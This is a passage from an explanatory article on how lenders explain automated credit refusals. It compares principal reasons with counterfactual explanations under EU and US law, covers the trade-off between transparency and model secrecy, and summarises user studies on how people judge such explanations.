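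The judgment also requires that the person can understand which of their data the system used. In its press release, the Court of Justice adds that they should understand how it used them. A single plan with two changes does neither. For the invented applicant, a more suitable explanation would list all five features and say what would have happened if each had been different:

| Feature | Value that would have led to approval, with the rest unchanged |
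|---|---|
| Annual income | $72,200 |
| Card utilisation | 37% |
| Recent inquiries | None; even zero would not have been enough |
| Savings account | None; having one would not have been enough |
| Age | 95 |

These figures ignore the action set, so they make poor advice. But according to the judgment, the right to information is mainly meant to let people give their view and contest the decision. Huang and Grote argue that people who contest a decision need to know about features such as age and gender. A lender that copied its recourse advice into a GDPR explanation would leave these features out.

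*SCHUFA* creates a practical difficulty because a bureau that calculates a score may not know the lender's cut-off. The bureau can say how different data would have changed the score, but only the lender can say whether the new score would have been high enough.

A lender or other company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the company can withhold it. An Austrian law normally denied people access to information if this would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice found the law incompatible with the GDPR.

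### Newer European rules

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, lets consumers request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, express their view, and request a review. Unlike those in Article 22 of the GDPR, these rights apply even when a person takes part in the decision. Member states must apply the rules from 20 November 2026.

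Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions involving certain high-risk AI systems the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The company using the system must provide the explanation, even if a human took part in the decision, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

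It is doubtful that refused borrowers can use Article 86 yet. The act's general start date was 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended text. In July 2026 the European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems of this type. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended act also exempts most high-risk systems that were in service before Chapter III's start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts private lenders' current models until at least December 2027. Lenders may also dispute whether a simple scorecard is an AI system at all.

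Principal reasons and counterfactuals would probably meet the various duties as follows:

| Duty | Principal reasons | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Yes | Not alone, because it can omit a principal reason |
| GDPR: procedure and principles actually applied | Not as bare names of features | Possibly, together with a list of the data used |
| Consumer Credit Directive: explanation of the assessment and its logic | In part | In part |
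| AI Act: system's role and main elements of the decision | The main elements, but not the system's role | Only the elements that it changes |
| Colorado: all the data, and a way to correct errors | No | No |

A lender that operates in several places could meet most of these duties with one letter containing the applicant's data, the points lost on each feature, and one or more sets of changes that would lead to approval. With a linear model, each part is exact and takes almost no computation.

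### Features are not actions

Barocas and colleagues regard principal reasons and counterfactuals as two forms of the same kind of explanation, because both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. Their objections therefore apply to the notices American lenders already send as much as to newer methods.

They argue that a change in a feature often doesn't correspond to any particular action. Suppose the invented applicant owes $8,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000. The applicant could lower utilisation to 50% by repaying $3,000, or by taking out another card with a $6,000 limit and repaying nothing. But the new card issuer would check their credit file, and the extra inquiry would lower their score by 0.4. If they also earned $10,000 more, as advised, their score would rise by only 0.9 and the lender would refuse them again.

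A modeller can put the actions themselves into the program. "Pay off $3,000" would add 0.9 to the score, and "take out another card" would add 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This requires only a few more constraints, but someone has to think of the second card, and no dataset lists the ways people can change their utilisation.

Barocas and colleagues also doubt that data alone can show how hard a change is. Asking applicants about their circumstances could help, but it leads to what the paper calls a paradox of autonomy. An explanation is supposed to respect people's freedom to decide how to respond, yet to give advice that suits them, the lender has to learn much more about their lives and make some of those choices for them.

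An interactive page would avoid part of this problem. The applicant could try different incomes and card balances and see whether each combination would be approved, without telling the lender why they prefer one. The solver could also complete a partial plan. For example, if the applicant planned to cut utilisation by 20 points, it could find the smallest further change needed for approval.

Another hidden assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. In a monotonic model, improving a favorable feature never lowers the score. A linear model meets this condition, so if earning $10,000 more would get an applicant approved, earning $12,000 more would too. A scorecard meets it only if the points never fall from one bin to the next, so it is worth checking the bins before giving advice. Lenders often decide on a price as well as on approval. If the invented lender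 offered its best interest rate only to people with a repayment probability of at least 90%, the applicant would need to raise their score by 2.097 to get it. Making only the smallest change needed for approval would get them a loan at a higher rate.

### Who chooses what to disclose?

Of the invented applicant's 160 permitted actions, 118 lead to approval, so the lender could truthfully recommend any of them. A bank that wanted more deposits might tell the applicant to cut utilisation by 30 points and open a savings account. The applicant would then be approved, but at a cost of 4.165 instead of 1.867. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind give decision-makers a great deal of largely unchecked power over applicants.

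With exact search, a regulator can check a lender's recommendations by solving the same program, provided the lender fixes its cost function and action set in advance and gives them to the regulator. Any difference in cost then shows that the lender departed from its own rules. With a heuristic search, a poor recommendation might instead be due to an unlucky starting point. The lender still chooses the cost function and could assign a low cost to opening an account, but it would have to do so openly and for every applicant.

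Lenders have some of the same freedom under Regulation B. In the example above, income was the second most important reason when the comparison group was all applicants, and the least important when the group was people just above the cut-off. Both lists are lawful, so a lender that preferred not to draw attention to income could choose the comparison that left it out.

### When an undisclosed feature changes

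Leaving features out also creates a risk for applicants who follow the explanation exactly. The invented applicant learns that lower utilisation and a higher income would lead to approval, but not that inquiries matter. While following the plan, they might apply to three lenders for a cheaper loan to pay off their cards. The three new inquiries would lower the score by 1.2, cancelling nearly all of the 1.3 they gained.

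A safety margin of that size would require the applicant to make much larger changes. The lender can more easily tell them what has to stay the same. The explanation could state that the plan works if they have no more than three recent inquiries, and that it doesn't matter whether they open a savings account. With a linear model, the lender needs to mention only features that could change in a way that lowers the score. It can leave out age, since each birthday adds 0.02 to the score.

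Listing the conditions takes one more sentence for a model with five features. For Russell's model of the FICO data, with 23 features, the full list could be longer than the advice. The lender could then mention only the conditions that applicants commonly break, or promise to honour the plan and attach the full list to the promise.

### Can explanations give the model away?

More detailed explanations also reveal more about the model, and a lender may worry that a competitor will use them to copy it. Linear models are especially easy to copy. If features can change continuously, the smallest change puts the applicant exactly on the decision boundary, so each explanation gives the thief one equation:

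b + w₁x′₁ + … + w_d x′_d = cut-off

The unknowns are the d weights and the difference between the intercept and the cut-off. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so d independent equations are normally enough to reproduce the lender's rule. For the invented lender, that means five explanations.

With scaled Euclidean distance, a thief who knows the scales can learn even more from one counterfactual, because it changes each feature in proportion to the feature's weight times the square of its scale. In the earlier example, the counterfactual raised income by $10,400 and cut utilisation by 21.7 points. Dividing these changes by the squared scales gives 10.4 / 225 = 0.0462 and −21.7 / 625 = −0.0347, which have the same ratio as the true weights, 0.04 and −0.03. Each counterfactual found with the weighted L1 distance reveals less because it usually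 changes fewer features.

Rounding to a grid helps the lender, because most plans then overshoot the cut-off and no longer give a thief an exact equation. But presenting a change as the smallest implies that every smaller one would fail. A thief who knows the cost function and the action set can therefore learn from the invented applicant's single explanation that 21 smaller changes would fail, as would making no change. Each alternative in a flipset also reveals more information.

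How much this matters depends on how people get the explanations. Collecting enough of them would be slow and conspicuous for someone who has to submit a genuine application each time, with proof of identity and income. The interactive page described above would be much easier to exploit, because a program could submit thousands of invented profiles. A lender could limit the number of attempts and let applicants vary only their own data. Principal reasons without numbers reveal far less, but are less useful for the same reason. Barocas and colleagues describe this conflict between usefulness and secrecy, and publishing the cost function so that others can check the advice makes it worse.

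### What do people think of these explanations?

*"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study with 19 people and online experiments with 325 and 65. Participants read about automated decisions on matters such as loans, car insurance and promotion at work. The researchers compared four styles of explanation. One showed how strongly each input had counted, which resembles principal reasons. Another showed how different an input would have had to be to change the result, which is a simple counterfactual. A third described a similar past case, and the fourth gave statistics about people in the same categories.

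When each participant saw only one explanation style, the style had no clear effect on how just they thought the decisions were, and the type of decision mattered more. Style made a difference only when participants could compare several. A refused borrower normally gets one letter from one lender, so the single-style result is closer to real life. It suggests that a counterfactual will not make a refusal seem fairer, though it may still be more useful.

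*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2021) examined usefulness more directly. Its online study, which covered credit scoring and employee satisfaction, compared ordinary counterfactuals with directive explanations, which also include ways to bring the change about. An ordinary counterfactual might specify a lower card balance, while a directive one might include ways of paying it off. Participants clearly preferred directive explanations (p < 0.001), but their preference varied with their circumstances and with how feasible they found the suggested actions. This supports the objection that features are not actions. The mixed-integer program can calculate the required balance but not the best way of reducing it, so a lender needs other knowledge to give that advice.

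In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski randomly varied how much people learned about an automated loan decision, from basic information alone to the same information with further explanations. The amount affected how adequate people found the explanation, and those who found it more adequate also trusted the system more. In their comments, people asked for explanations that were consistent with each other, that showed whether more of a feature helps or hurts, and that they could act on. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to show the direction of a feature's effect or to give explanations applicants can act on. A letter that combined principal reasons with a counterfactual could meet all three requests, as long as it explained why the two mention different features.

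These studies, like the interviews by Choudhury and colleagues described earlier, used imaginary decisions. They measured opinions and preferences, and none followed refused borrowers to see whether they later got a loan.

### From questionnaires to loans

The research on computing counterfactuals doesn't fill this gap, because Ustun and colleagues, Russell and Navas-Palencia tested their programs on existing datasets, not on lenders' letters. American credit bureaus offer score simulators, which are similar commercial tools, but these don't search for the smallest change and can't guarantee that a particular lender will approve an applicant who reaches the simulated score.

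Counteroffers also resemble counterfactual explanations. A lender that refuses to lend $20,000 but offers $15,000 has told the applicant one change that would lead to approval, and the applicant can accept it at once. In the United States, however, the commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to keep a counteroffer open for any particular period.

Some field evidence suggests that information about credit scores can change behaviour. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 customers of an American student lender. Customers who received messages reminding them that they could look up their credit score became slightly less likely to fall behind on payments. The messages contained no counterfactuals, and the study measured payments and scores, not loan approvals.

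A lender could test counterfactuals in the same way, by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either the usual notice or the same notice with a set of changes sufficient for approval. If 10% of the first group got a loan within a year and the counterfactual raised this to 12%, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lender would also have to record whether the new borrowers repaid, because approvals alone can't show that the counterfactual helped them.
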